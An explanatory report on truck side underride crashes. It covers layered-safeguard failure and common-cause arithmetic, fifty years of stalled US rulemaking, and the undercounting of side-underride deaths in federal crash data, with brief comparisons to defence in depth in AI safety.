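# Why known gaps between overlapping safeguards stay open: truck side underride and AI

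## Layered safeguards and the failures they share

Side underride is a crash in which a car slides beneath the side of a truck trailer. The car's bumper, crumple zone and airbags can do very little even when they are in good order, because the trailer passes above them and enters the cabin at head height. The US Department of Transportation said in the late 1960s that it intended to require side protection on large vehicles, but as of 2026 no federal rule does so. Side underride is a well-documented example of a wider problem. Makers of cars, nuclear plants and, more recently, AI systems protect people with several safeguards at once and count on each to catch what the others miss. Some events get past all of them, and people can know about such an event for decades without preventing it.

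### How a car goes under a trailer

The floor of a typical semitrailer sits nearly four feet above the road, according to an investigation by ProPublica and FRONTLINE. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded body that crash-tests vehicles, puts the clearance under a common box trailer at about 110 centimetres. IIHS (2023) noted in a letter to regulators that 88 percent of vehicles from model years 2018 to 2022 have hoods lower than that.

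The front of a car is built to crumple and absorb the force of a collision, while sensors detect the impact and trigger the airbags and the pretensioners that tighten the seat belts. These protections depend on the front of the car hitting something solid. GAO's *Truck Underride Guards* (2019), a study by the auditing office of the US Congress, explains that in an underride the first hard contact may come at the hood or, worse, at the windshield. The pillars that hold up the roof then collapse, and often the airbags never deploy. In 2017 Ricardo Marcos, a mechanic, was driving home from work in McAllen, Texas, when he came upon a truck turning out of a driveway, its 53-foot trailer blocking the road in both directions. His Hyundai, travelling at more than 40 mph, wedged beneath the trailer. The impact tore apart the top half of the car and killed him.

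Tests on the backs of trailers, where federal rules do require a guard, show how much the outcome of a crash depends on where the car makes contact. IIHS's *New crash tests* (2013) used the 2010 Chevrolet Malibu, which had the institute's top safety rating. In a 40 mph crash into a barrier, readings from the dummy in the driver's seat had indicated that serious injury was unlikely. Engineers then ran the same model into parked trailers at 35 mph. The readings were generally low when the rear guard held, but when it broke, the head and neck readings were so high that a real driver would have died, even though the car was going slower than in the barrier test.

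IIHS ran its first tests of a side guard in the spring of 2017. In both, a midsize car struck the centre of a 53-foot trailer at 35 mph. One trailer had a fibreglass skirt, a panel that improves aerodynamics. The car slid under the trailer, lost part of its roof and became wedged there. The other trailer had the AngelWing, a steel guard from Airflow Deflector. The guard bent but stopped the car from going underneath, and the airbags and belt restrained the dummy properly (Claims Journal, 2017).

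In August the institute repeated the guard test at 40 mph, which involves 30 percent more energy. The guard held again, and the dummy's readings pointed to a low likelihood of injury, according to IIHS's *Side guard on semitrailer prevents underride in 40 mph test* (2017). For contrast, IIHS cited the earlier skirt test, in which the car went under the trailer at 35 mph. It reported no skirt test at 40 mph, which would have added little given that result.

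Only two of these three crashes involved a guard, and both used the same design. All three cars hit the middle of the trailer, whereas real cars often hit at an angle. The wheels of the truck and trailer protect about 28 percent of a 53-foot trailer's length, and the AngelWing raises that to only 62 percent. The tests show that a side guard can keep a car from going under a trailer at up to 40 mph, but they don't show how many lives a fleet of guarded trailers would save.

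A trailer can look guarded against side underride when it is not. Many trailers have aerodynamic skirts, and some have "lateral protection devices", light rails or panels that keep cyclists and pedestrians from falling in front of the rear wheels. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, explains in *Side Underride Guards* (2023) that neither is generally strong enough to stop a car. According to NHTSA's *Side Underride Protection* (2024), one maker of a skirt-type cyclist guard told the agency that its product could protect car occupants at relative speeds of up to 12 mph. Some countries require the cyclist guards, but as of 2023 none required a side guard that can stop a car.

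### Barriers with holes

Layered defence, or defence in depth, means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The standard example is the nuclear industry, where operators try to keep a plant running normally but also install surveillance systems and prepare emergency responses in case that fails. Road safety has adopted the same idea. IIHS's *New federal rule on truck underride protection does not go far enough* calls for "redundant safety interventions", including better underride protection, so that a mistake on the road does not end in serious injury. AI developers have adopted it too. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it when discussing misuse. Dung and Mai attribute the trend to the fact that no single technique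 is reliable enough on its own.

Psychologist James Reason gave the best-known account of how layered defences fail, which he summarised in *Human error: models and management* (2000). He compared each barrier to a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in successive slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips and violations by front-line workers, such as pilots and nurses, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and rule-makers, and can remain harmless for years until something triggers them. Reason thought latent conditions were the better target for prevention because people can find and correct them before anyone is hurt.

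A crash like the one in Texas involves both. The truck pulling out across traffic is an active failure, which could take many forms. The trailer's height is a latent condition that is the same on every trip. The holes always line up under the side of a trailer because its height makes the hole in every slice, so the cheese image can mislead a little here by suggesting that they lined up by bad luck. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail for a single reason, and adding more safeguards of the same sort does not help.

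The sociologist Charles Perrow had a more basic objection to adding layers of safeguards. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody fully foresees and where trouble spreads faster than people can respond. Each added safeguard is one more part that can fail or interfere with the others. One of his cases is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. In 1966 a piece of metal that the designers had added late, as a safety measure, broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

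Truckers make a similar argument. Lewie Pugh, an executive of a US association of independent drivers, told ProPublica that side guards would probably save lives in some situations and cause deaths in others. Truckers' suspicion has a precedent in a 1975 federal rule that required anti-lock brakes on large trucks and trailers. The early systems were so prone to failure that they left some drivers with no way to stop. NHTSA also says side guards might strain trailer floors, get in the way of inspections or catch on road structures.

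The usual reply to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied flight operations on US aircraft carriers in the 1980s. Few workplaces are more complex or leave less room for error. The crews repeatedly checked one another's work, and the researchers credited this redundancy with much of the ships' safety record. This is evidence that layers can make a complex system safer when people train constantly and watch for trouble, but it is weaker evidence that layers usually have that effect.

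Perrow's objection applies most strongly to safeguards that act on the rest of the system, as an anti-lock brake does. A steel side guard has no sensors or software and takes no control away from the driver. It adds weight and stress and reduces clearance, all of which engineers can measure on a working trailer. The objection is a good reason to test a new layer before requiring it, but it does not show that the layer will do net harm.

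### The arithmetic of joint failure

The value of layered safeguards depends mostly on whether they fail independently, and Dung and Mai give the two extremes. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard.

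Most real systems lie somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often estimate the middle ground with the beta-factor model, which came out of nuclear safety work in the 1970s. Call each safeguard's probability of failure p. A fraction β of those failures comes from a cause that disables every safeguard at once, and the rest strike each safeguard separately. For n safeguards, the probability of joint failure is approximately

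βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the separate part is 0.09ⁿ.

| Number of safeguards | Joint failure if all failures are independent | Joint failure if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

Under these assumptions, ten safeguards do no better than a single one that fails one time in a hundred. That failure rate is a hundred million times higher than it would be if all failures were independent, even though nine-tenths of each safeguard's failures still are. The second safeguard helps a great deal and the third helps somewhat, but the fourth to the tenth together remove only about 0.07 of a percentage point. The term βp does not depend on the number of safeguards, so adding more of the same kind cannot bring the risk below it. Adding a different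 kind of safeguard, one that also fails one time in ten but is not affected by the shared cause, cuts the joint failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A side guard is meant to be this kind of addition to a car's own equipment, because it gives the bumper something to hit.

For two safeguards there is an exact formula. Score each safeguard 1 when it fails and 0 when it works. A score of this kind has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The covariance of the two scores, which measures how far they move together, equals the probability that both safeguards fail minus p₁p₂. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives

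P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures have correlation r, the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.09r. With r = 0, that is 1 percent. With r = 0.3, which most people would call modest, it is 3.7 percent, and the second safeguard fails 37 percent of the time when the first has failed, instead of 10 percent.

The formula also implies that a less reliable safeguard can be the better one to build next. Replacing the second safeguard with one that fails twice as often, one time in five, but independently of the first, reduces joint failure from 3.7 percent to 2 percent. Dung and Mai similarly argue that AI researchers can have reason to prioritize a technique that fails in different conditions from the others over a more reliable one that fails alongside them. They tentatively found that many of the AI techniques they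 compared share failure modes.

In practice, β and r are hard to know. Engineers estimate them from records of past failures, which may not exist for rare or new conditions. An average can also hide where the failures cluster. Suppose that in one crash in a hundred, the type of crash makes every safeguard in the car fail. The joint failure rate then cannot fall below one in a hundred, however well the equipment works in the other ninety-nine. Tests that only run cars into barriers, like the one in which the Malibu earned its top rating, will never reveal those failures.

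### Gaps with a remedy and gaps without one

A known gap is a documented way for safeguards to fail together that the responsible parties have acknowledged but not closed. Side underride fits this definition. *Cost-benefit analysis of side underride guards for new semitrailers* (2026) calls the harm "well documented", and there is still no federal requirement for guards. NHTSA disputes how many deaths guards would prevent, but not the danger. Its *Side Impact Guards for Combination Truck-Trailers* (2023) came out against guards on cost, but adds that the analysis "supports the value of mitigating" these crashes. Acknowledgement is part of the definition because it rules out the simplest explanation for inaction, that nobody in charge knew.

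Some known gaps have an available remedy, meaning one that somebody has built, tested and put on sale, while others have no known remedy. For side underride, a remedy is available only for impacts of up to 40 mph. Trailer owners can buy a guard and fit it to existing trailers, and NHTSA assumed that at these speeds it would prevent 97 percent of deaths in the underrides it is meant to stop. Above 40 mph, the agency had no data showing that the guard would save anyone, and it points out that people might die from the force of the collision even if the guard held.

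An AI counterpart to the second kind is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, as quoted by Dung and Mai, "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs".

The two kinds of gap persist for different reasons. Where a remedy exists, somebody with the power to install or require it has decided against it or has never had to decide. That depends on who pays, who benefits, how officials count the benefit, and who can compel whom. Where no remedy is known, willing people with money can fund research but cannot yet fix the problem. Until they can, the people responsible can limit exposure to the hazard, accept it, or give up the activity. A company that describes a fixable gap as an unsolved research problem gains an excuse for waiting, while a legislature that mistakes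 an unsolved problem for a fixable one will write a rule that nobody can obey.

The line between them also moves, partly in response to what regulators do. The AngelWing came out of a meeting that IIHS hosted in May 2016, where the head of Airflow Deflector met Perry Ponder, an engineer who had already designed a side guard. Fifteen months later, their product had passed the 40 mph test. Other designs have developed more slowly. Trailer manufacturers told GAO that they were unlikely to keep developing side guards unless NHTSA first studied how well the guards work and what they cost. When NHTSA did the study, it left out designs that were not yet finished, tested and on sale, and the AngelWing was the only guard it assessed.

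## Side underride rulemaking from 1967 to 2026

In 2019, trailer makers told GAO that they were waiting for NHTSA to study side guards. By then, federal officials had been putting off a decision for fifty years. NHTSA could have required guards on new trailers at any point after 1970, Congress could have ordered it to do so, and manufacturers and trucking companies could have fitted guards voluntarily. Whoever faced the question usually waited for another body's report or another study, and rarely refused outright.

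### From the Mansfield crash to the 1971 withdrawal

In 1967 a car carrying the actress Jayne Mansfield ran into the back of a slow-moving truck in Louisiana and slid under the trailer. Mansfield and two other people died. Federal regulations then required a rear guard on large trucks, but it could hang 30 inches above the road and had to meet no strength standard. The Department of Transportation began looking into underride within days, according to ProPublica, and in 1969 it announced plans for a tougher rear guard.

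The department also said it meant to require side protection after further studies, Trucking Dive reports, so even the original promise delayed the decision. The Truck Trailer Manufacturers Association (TTMA) filed an objection to side protection the same year.

The industry disliked the rear guard too. The American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents large trucking companies, complained to the department in 1970 of a "heavy cost penalty". TTMA thought it would be "far more practical" to require Volkswagen and other compact-car makers to build larger vehicles, which were less likely to slip under a truck. Car buyers rather than trailer buyers would then have paid for the remedy.

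Congress created NHTSA in 1970, and the new agency inherited the proposed rear-guard rule. It withdrew the proposal in 1971, saying the benefits "would not be commensurate with the costs". The plan for the sides lapsed too. Officials had announced that they intended to regulate the sides but had never proposed a rule, so the agency did not have to formally withdraw anything or publish its reasons. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, made recommendations on underride in 1971, 2014 and 2023, but it cannot enforce them.

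### "Not cost effective"

NHTSA then concentrated on the backs of trailers, where a stronger standard took effect in 1998. While preparing that standard in 1991, it also considered side guards and concluded that they were "not cost effective". The agency could have acted alone, and this time it did not defer to anyone. It treated the question as answered, and in 2023 it cited the 1991 conclusion as an earlier finding.

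*Cost-benefit analysis of side underride guards for new semitrailers* reports that a 2021 Freedom of Information Act request found no data, analysis or other records at NHTSA to support that conclusion. The paper's author, Eric Hein, has a stake in the matter. His teenage son Riley died in a side underride crash in 2015, and he now directs the Institute for Safer Trucking, which campaigns for guards. Agencies also lose files over thirty years, so the lack of records does not prove that the calculations were never done. But nobody outside the agency can check them or see whether they would still hold for guards designed since.

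### Petitions, and a study in place of a rule

In 2013 the Truck Safety Coalition, a network of crash survivors and victims' families, petitioned NHTSA for better underride protection. The following year the agency agreed to work on rear guards and postponed a decision on side guards. It began researching side guards only after GAO recommended doing so in March 2019. In 2023 it opened a side-guard rulemaking, partly in response to the 2013 petition, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

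A second petition, in 2021, went to a different office, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation. In it, Marianne Karth, who had lost two daughters in a rear underride crash, asked the office to treat the lack of a side guard as a safety defect. A new federal standard normally applies only to vehicles built after it takes effect, but a defect finding can lead to a recall of vehicles already on the road. The office denied the petition.

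Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican, introduced a bill to require side guards three times between 2017 and 2023, but it never left committee. They did get a provision into the infrastructure act of November 2021 that required the Transportation Department to assess whether side guards on new trailers were feasible and what they would cost and achieve. Congress left the decision on a rule to the department, which then had to publish its findings for comment and report to Congress on whether it intended to develop a requirement.

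NHTSA published its findings in April 2023 in an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a nonbinding request for information that may precede a proposed rule. It estimated that the costs of guards would far exceed their benefits. By late July it had received 2,072 comments. Of these, 1,827 came from individuals supporting a submission by the League of American Bicyclists, which wanted the agency to count the cyclists and pedestrians whom guards might save. Most of the technical argument was in the other 245. Safety groups objected that NHTSA had left out crashes at higher speeds, and trucking groups objected that many kinds of trailer could not take a guard.

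The report to Congress was supposed to contain a decision. In June 2024, however, NHTSA told Congress that the department would "defer determining whether to develop performance requirements" until an advisory committee had given its recommendations and the agency had finished analysing the comments.

### The advisory committee splits

The 2021 act also created the committee. Its members included relatives of crash victims, safety advocates, trailer makers, truck operators, insurers, police and engineers. They met six times over about a year, and on 18 June 2024 they issued a report of some 400 pages in two parts that contradicted each other.

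A slim majority wanted side guards on semitrailers and single-unit trucks (whose cab and cargo body share one frame) to protect cyclists and pedestrians as well as people in cars. Press accounts differ on whether the recommendation covered older trailers or only new ones. According to Trailer/Body Builders' *NHTSA extends review of side underride guard proposal* (2025), the majority also wanted NHTSA to withdraw its 2023 notice or reissue it with a new cost-benefit analysis that addressed the criticisms. The majority found that the department had made "no substantial progress" over fifty years.

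The minority, which included ATA and the trailer maker Utility, called for more research on how well guards work and what other effects they might have. Transport Topics' *Divided Final Report Issued on Side Underride Protection* quotes the minority's list of possible harms. Guards might damage trailers, leave them stuck on raised ground such as railway crossings, or displace cargo. A trailer with a heavy guard can carry less freight, so moving the rest takes extra trips, which add to the risk of a crash.

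The two sides also argued over procedure. The committee's charter called for "written consensus advice", although the act that created the committee had no such wording. In February 2024 the members voted to define consensus as a simple majority. Todd Spencer, president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), accused the safety advocates of having "manipulated their numerical advantage". The minority also complained that the final report contained much material the committee had never discussed. If so, it is fair to give those parts less weight, but that does not affect whether guards work.

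Utility gave conflicting accounts of a crash test in which it ran a car into the end of its own guard, with only 30 percent of the car's width overlapping the guard. Hein reports that in 2022 the company told NHTSA that the dummy "survived the impact", and told a safety advocate that the guard had prevented intrusion into the passenger compartment. In the committee's report, the company said the guard had "dramatically failed to prevent passenger-compartment intrusion" in the same test. That contradicts what it told the advocate but is compatible with what it told NHTSA, since a dummy can survive an intrusion.

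The department had said it would wait for the committee's advice, but the committee's report contained one recommendation to act and another to wait, so officials could cite it in support of either. This split was likely because the committee included both representatives of the industry that would pay for guards and families of people who had died in crashes with trucks that lacked them.

### How the deferrals became circular

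The committee's report satisfied the first of NHTSA's two conditions in the same month that the agency set them. Only the comments remained.

On 3 July 2024 Hein petitioned the defects office to investigate all box-type semitrailers, arguing that a trailer without side guards is defective. NHTSA's closing record, *Semi-Trailer Side Underride Guards* (2025), puts the number of trailers at about 2.7 million. The office looked for a pattern of injuries or deaths linked to a particular make, model or model year and found none. This method is suited to finding a bad weld in one company's product, but it cannot identify a hazard that nearly every trailer shares, because no make stands out. The records were also poor. Hein had submitted files on 49 crashes, of which 29 might have involved the right kind of trailer, and only two of those 29 files identified the trailer's make, model and year.

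NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition, DP24-004* (2025), published on 1 April, bases the refusal on the office's view that the issues "are best addressed through its recent rulemaking" and through continuing work under the 2021 act, rather than on the missing pattern. According to the notice, the rulemaking staff were still reviewing the comments, and the advisory committee had ended its work the previous June, although its charter ran for another year.

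Each office and company could give a respectable reason for waiting. A defects office may reasonably prefer a general rule to a recall of 2.7 million trailers, rule-writers are supposed to read comments, and manufacturers do not want to build to a standard that might change. But together these reasons formed a loop. Manufacturers were waiting for NHTSA, whose defects office relied on its rulemaking office, which had no deadline. The trade groups on the committee wanted NHTSA to wait for more research, much of which would have to come from NHTSA or the manufacturers. Karth complained to Trucking Dive, "The industry is still saying, 'We have to do more research.'"

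The government's regulatory agenda, where agencies list the rules they are working on and the next expected dates, shows that the last step was repeatedly delayed. FreightWaves reported in *Trailer side-guard rule likely delayed until at least October 2024* (2023) that NHTSA expected to spend the next ten months "analyzing comments". The entry then reappeared with later dates.

| Agenda | Date given for "analyzing comments" |
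|---|---|
| Late 2023 | October 2024 |
| Fall 2024 | December 2024 |
| September 2025 | January 2026 |
| July 2026 | July 2026 |

The White House released the 2026 agenda on 3 July (Dobkin, *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda*, 2026). The agenda gives no date for a proposed or final rule on side guards, according to Overdrive's *Broker transparency, AEBs, EPA emissions* (2026). The comment period had closed three years earlier.

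### The 2026 bills in Congress

On 4 February 2026 Gillibrand and four other Democrats introduced the Stop Underrides Act 2.0, which would require NHTSA to issue a rule. Guards on new trailers and single-unit trucks would have to prevent intrusion at impact speeds of up to 40 mph, the speed at which the AngelWing has passed a test. NHTSA would have 18 months to issue the rule, and the industry would have two more years to comply, according to a summary by congress.wiki. The sponsors dropped the requirement in earlier versions that owners retrofit existing trailers, according to FreightWaves' *Legislation would require crash protection on new trucks*.

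The bill has not yet advanced despite the concession. The House version went to the Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure the day it was introduced. In August 2026, PolicySoup's tracking page *H.R. 7354 (119th) Congressional Activities* still listed it there, with no hearing or other activity.

A large transport bill is the likelier route into law, since the 2021 provision passed that way. Overdrive's July survey of pending trucking rules mentions the 2026 highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, in connection with freight brokers and new trucking companies but not side guards. This is only weak evidence that the bill omits side guards.

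### Who pays and who benefits

The company that buys a trailer would pay for the guard and haul its weight on every trip. People in other vehicles would get nearly all the protection, because truck drivers are rarely hurt in these crashes. Hein puts the price at $1,500 to $4,500 per trailer, depending on the design and installer, which is about 3 to 10 percent of the price of a new $45,000 box trailer. A company that fits guards voluntarily also competes with companies that don't. A federal rule would remove that disadvantage by making every buyer of a new trailer pay for guards.

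Utility's experience suggests there is little demand for side guards without a rule. The company supplied customers with 65 sets to try in service for $1 a year. No customer asked for more, and the company concluded that it "cannot give the guards away". This is good evidence that trucking companies do not want guards even when the guards themselves are almost free. It is much weaker evidence about whether guards are worth having, because the motorists who would benefit were not Utility's customers.

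In public, the industry mostly argues that other safety measures should come first and that side guards are unproven. Dan Horvath, ATA's head of safety policy, told ProPublica that "resources are not limitless" and that a trucking company should spend them on preventing crashes, for example with automatic braking. ATA has told Congress that there is not "sufficient science" on side guards. TTMA says it would support them "if they ever become both justified and technologically feasible". OOIDA, whose members are individual drivers and small firms, worries that a mandate would burden them most.

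Some of these objections are reasonable, because a few dozen trailers cannot show how guards would perform across a fleet of more than two million, on every loading ramp and railway crossing in the country. Airflow Deflector, which sells the AngelWing, says the guard has covered more than a million miles without harming a trailer, but the figure is the company's own and the distance is small for trucking. However, trailer makers and trucking companies are best placed to run larger trials themselves, which weakens their position. Most of the major trailer makers hold patents on side guards, and one of them, Wabash National, patented several designs but put none into production.

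### Industry influence on a federal study

The best-documented case of pressure on officials concerns the lighter guards that protect cyclists and pedestrians. *DOT Researchers Suggested a Way to Make Big Trucks Safer* (Mehrotra and Thompson, 2023) reconstructs it from emails, meeting notes and successive drafts. In 2017, researchers at the Volpe Center, a research arm of the Transportation Department, began studying these guards. They drafted a report suggesting that the department consider requiring them on heavy trucks.

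In July 2018 Quon Kwan, the official supervising the project, told industry leaders at ATA's headquarters that such a recommendation was under consideration. They questioned the cost and the benefit on long-haul trucks, and feared it would become a "weapon" in lawsuits against trucking companies. Kwan promised to let them review the draft, and later assured an ATA executive that the public would not see their comments. In a conference call that December, ATA's representatives called the guards "band-aid" solutions, and Kwan told them that the department was not planning to regulate. Kwan then instructed the researchers: "PLEASE delete any mention of a recommendation to develop … any regulation." The report published in May 2020 was 66 pages long, about half the length of the draft, and made no recommendations.

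The department denies that ATA's lobbying changed the report. It says NHTSA suggested leaving out the recommendation because the data did not support one, and that "outside influence was not a contributing factor". The drafts give this some support, because they show that NHTSA staff had their own objections. Staff calculated that the guards would cost $600 to $4,500 per vehicle and save at most 18 lives a year, while the Volpe researchers calculated $440 to $1,850 and up to 52 lives. If the agency believed its own figures, it would have opposed the recommendation without prompting from ATA.

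Both pressures pushed toward the same outcome, so the documents cannot show which one determined it. According to the documents, a trade group got private access to a draft about its own members' costs. Kwan said the department did not normally allow such access. Kwan, who retired in 2019, regretted weakening the report.

In January 2020 NHTSA's acting head, James Owens, asked Volpe to take down a web page on side guards because, according to a Volpe researcher's email, Karth was citing it to press NHTSA for a rule. Volpe has since restored the page.

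Trailer makers have also kept information from the public. In 2004 Utility and ten other manufacturers signed an agreement to share material with one another for defending underride lawsuits and to keep it confidential. A lawyer for TTMA arranged the agreement, which became known only when Hein sued Utility over Riley's death. It covered expert reports and other factual material that could have helped NHTSA, which was short of data, though it did not require the companies to mislead the agency.

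### Rules that Congress did order

NHTSA is slow to issue rules even when Congress requires them. Laws passed in 2012 and 2015 ordered it to issue 22 rules. By 2022 it had issued six, all late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process*. GAO (2022) found that better project management could reduce the delays. According to NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024), by December 2024 the agency had completed 38 of the 57 rulemakings required by the transport acts of 2012, 2015 and 2021, including only four of the 11 from the 2021 act.

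A side-guard rule has lower priority than all of these because Congress has never ordered one. Any time staff spend on it reduces the time they have for work that the law requires.

The agency also shrank by 30 percent, from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). The Trump administration asked for a 6.8 percent cut in the agency's funding for the 2026 fiscal year, and Congress provided $23 million less than the administration requested. In late 2025, Sen. Markey's office (2025) complained that NHTSA had sent Congress no rulemaking status reports that year, although the law requires two.

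But a lack of staff explains only part of the delay. NHTSA had enough staff in 1971 and 1991, when it rejected guards because of their cost. With more money from the 2021 act, it completed 37 final rules and published 25 proposals in the three years to December 2024. One of those final rules, issued in May 2024, required automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. In 2026 the agency still had enough capacity for its leaders' priorities. The law firm Sidley counted at least fifteen rulemakings on autonomous vehicles in that year's agenda from NHTSA and its sister agency for trucking.

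### States and cities

Without a federal rule, a state could try to write its own. Federal law stops states from setting a different standard where a federal one covers the same aspect of a vehicle's performance, but no federal standard covers the sides of trailers. The Constitution also limits what states can require. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law requiring a particular shape of mudguard on trucks because it burdened interstate trade too heavily. A state that required side guards on every trailer entering its territory could expect a similar challenge.

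California came closest with a 2024 bill, SB 961, that originally combined side guards on trucks with speed-warning devices in new vehicles. Legislators dropped the side-guard provision before passing the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the rest. Newsom argued that NHTSA already regulates vehicle safety and was evaluating speed-warning systems, so state rules would create a patchwork and could disrupt the federal work. The same argument would apply to side guards as long as NHTSA is analysing comments.

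Cities have avoided the legal problem by acting as customers. After trucks killed two cyclists in Portland, Oregon, in 2007, the city fitted lightweight guards to about a dozen of its own vehicles. New York, Boston, Chicago and Washington later required guards on trucks they own or hire. A city can impose this cost because it pays, directly or through its contractors, and its residents benefit. But these are mostly lighter guards meant for cyclists, fitted to urban trucks, and they don't protect people in a car that hits a long-haul trailer on a highway.

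Congress may now further limit what states can require. In August 2026, ATA endorsed the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act, a bill meant to keep vehicle safety rules consistent across all states (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*). Trucking companies have a practical reason to want consistent rules, since a trailer may cross several states in a day. The effect on side guards would depend on whether the law barred state rules only where a federal standard exists or also where NHTSA has never set one. In the second case, states would also have to wait for NHTSA to act.

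## How the deaths were undercounted

The case for or against a side-guard rule depends partly on how many people die in side underrides. NHTSA puts the number at 89 a year, while Eric Hein puts it at about 300. Nearly all of these deaths are in the federal Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), which NHTSA has run since 1975 and which covers everyone who dies within 30 days of a crash on a US public road. But the records often omit that the car went under the truck.

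### From the roadside to the national database

In a kind of crash common in NHTSA's files, a driver fails to stop at an intersection and hits the side of a trailer that is crossing or turning left. The car goes underneath and the driver dies. A police officer fills in the state's crash report form. A FARS analyst, a state employee with federal training, reads the form alongside records such as the death certificate and turns them into more than 140 coded entries, which NHTSA's statisticians then count.

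Police officers may not use the word "underride" when they record a crash. In 2019, GAO found that police had no standard definition of the term. In one state, a local police official thought more than half of the car's hood had to be under the trailer, while the state police counted any amount. Police academies teach little or nothing about underrides, and one local official said the average officer would probably not know how to identify one.

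The form may also lack a field for underride. GAO looked at the forms that the 50 states and the District of Columbia were using in October 2018, and only 17 had one. Another 32 had an "undercarriage" option among the points of impact or damage, and California and Hawaii had neither. Officers used the undercarriage option inconsistently. In one state, the state police told GAO they would select it for an underride, but a local officer said local police would describe the crash in the narrative instead.

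The design of the form seems to affect how many underride deaths a state reports. The number fell significantly in one state after it removed its underride field and rose significantly in another that added one. States choose their fields partly according to their safety priorities, and two state police departments told GAO that they had no underride field because underride was not a priority. That reasoning is circular, since a state that doesn't record underrides will find few of them. In another state, an official who did not usually look at the data checked it and found that underrides made up 16 percent of the state's fatal large-truck crashes in 2017, more than the official had expected.

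The analyst then has to choose a code. For many years the options included several kinds of underride, "unknown", and zero, which until 2011 meant "No Underride or Override". In 2012 NHTSA changed the label to "No Underride or Override Noted". A zero could therefore mean that no underride occurred or that nobody mentioned one, and a statistician who reads every zero as "no underride" will undercount underrides. Before 1994 FARS had no separate entry for underride. Analysts could record one only as a vehicle's initial or principal point of impact, and any other underride went uncounted.

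### NHTSA's review of the 2017 crashes

To find out how many underrides the analysts had missed, NHTSA went back to the police reports from 2017. It started with 203 fatal two-vehicle crashes in which the front or top of a car, van or light truck had hit the side of a tractor-trailer. The states supplied reports on 188 of them, of which 184 fit the criteria. Two engineers, assigned at random from a group of eight, reviewed each crash. They read the narratives, diagrams and witness interviews, and NHTSA's crash investigators checked their conclusions.

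The engineers found 92 underrides where FARS had 52, and could not classify nine crashes. They identified underrides in 44 crashes that FARS had not recorded as such, and rejected only a handful that it had. The police had often supplied the necessary information, writing in some reports that the car was underneath the trailer, that the trailer's wheels had run over it, or that it had passed right through and had gouge marks on its roof. Analysts had coded many of these crashes as "no underride" and had never used the "unknown" code.

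The 92 underrides killed 100 people, and another nine died in the crashes that the engineers could not classify. NHTSA assumed that underride was as common among those nine deaths as among the rest, which added 4.8 and brought the total to about 105. FARS had 59. The correction factor is therefore

104.8 ÷ 59 ≈ 1.78

which means 78 percent more deaths than FARS had recorded. From 2008 to 2017, FARS recorded an average of 50 side-underride deaths a year in crashes of this kind, and 50 × 1.78 = 89.

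This calculation assumes that analysts missed the same proportion every year, but 2017 may not have been typical. FARS shows 68 side-underride deaths for that year, the most in the decade, in the slightly larger set of crashes behind the ten-year average. If analysts were more thorough in 2017, the correction is too small for the other years. A different method avoids this problem by starting from all deaths in crashes of this kind, whether or not the car went under. There were 212 of these a year. The engineers attributed 105 of the 196 deaths they reviewed, or 53 percent, to underride crashes, and applying that share to the 212 gives about 113 deaths a year. If 2017 instead had unusually many underrides, 89 is the better estimate.

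The undercount was proportionally largest among the slower crashes, where a guard is most likely to work. The engineers found about 13 underride deaths in crashes they judged to be below 40 mph, while FARS had five. NHTSA considered these numbers too small to rely on and used the overall correction in its main estimate. The engineers also had little information about speed. GAO reports that for 2017, FARS had no speed for 72 percent of the deaths in underrides where the truck entered the passenger compartment.

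Commenting on the analysis, IIHS (2023) argued that the engineers had probably missed some underrides too, because most of the files had no photographs. Without photographs, the engineers relied largely on the same documents as the FARS analysts. Three earlier studies that used photographs had found underride in 69 to 72 percent of crashes into the sides of trailers, while NHTSA found it in 53 percent of the crashes it could classify.

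This comparison is weaker than it looks because two of the three studies drew on the same federal investigation of truck crashes from 2001 to 2003, and the third included only 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA's set also includes cars that hit the tractor, which has less room underneath than the trailer. But IIHS is right that a photograph of the car can settle the question when a written report does not.

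### Deaths outside NHTSA's criteria

The correction applies only to crashes that met NHTSA's criteria, one of which was that exactly two vehicles were involved. NHTSA explains that it is hard to tell which impact killed someone in a larger pile-up, and that 80 percent of light-vehicle crashes into the sides of tractor-trailers involve only two vehicles. IIHS found a similar proportion. Of 73 crashes in which side underride caused the worst injury to someone in a car, 18 involved more than two vehicles.

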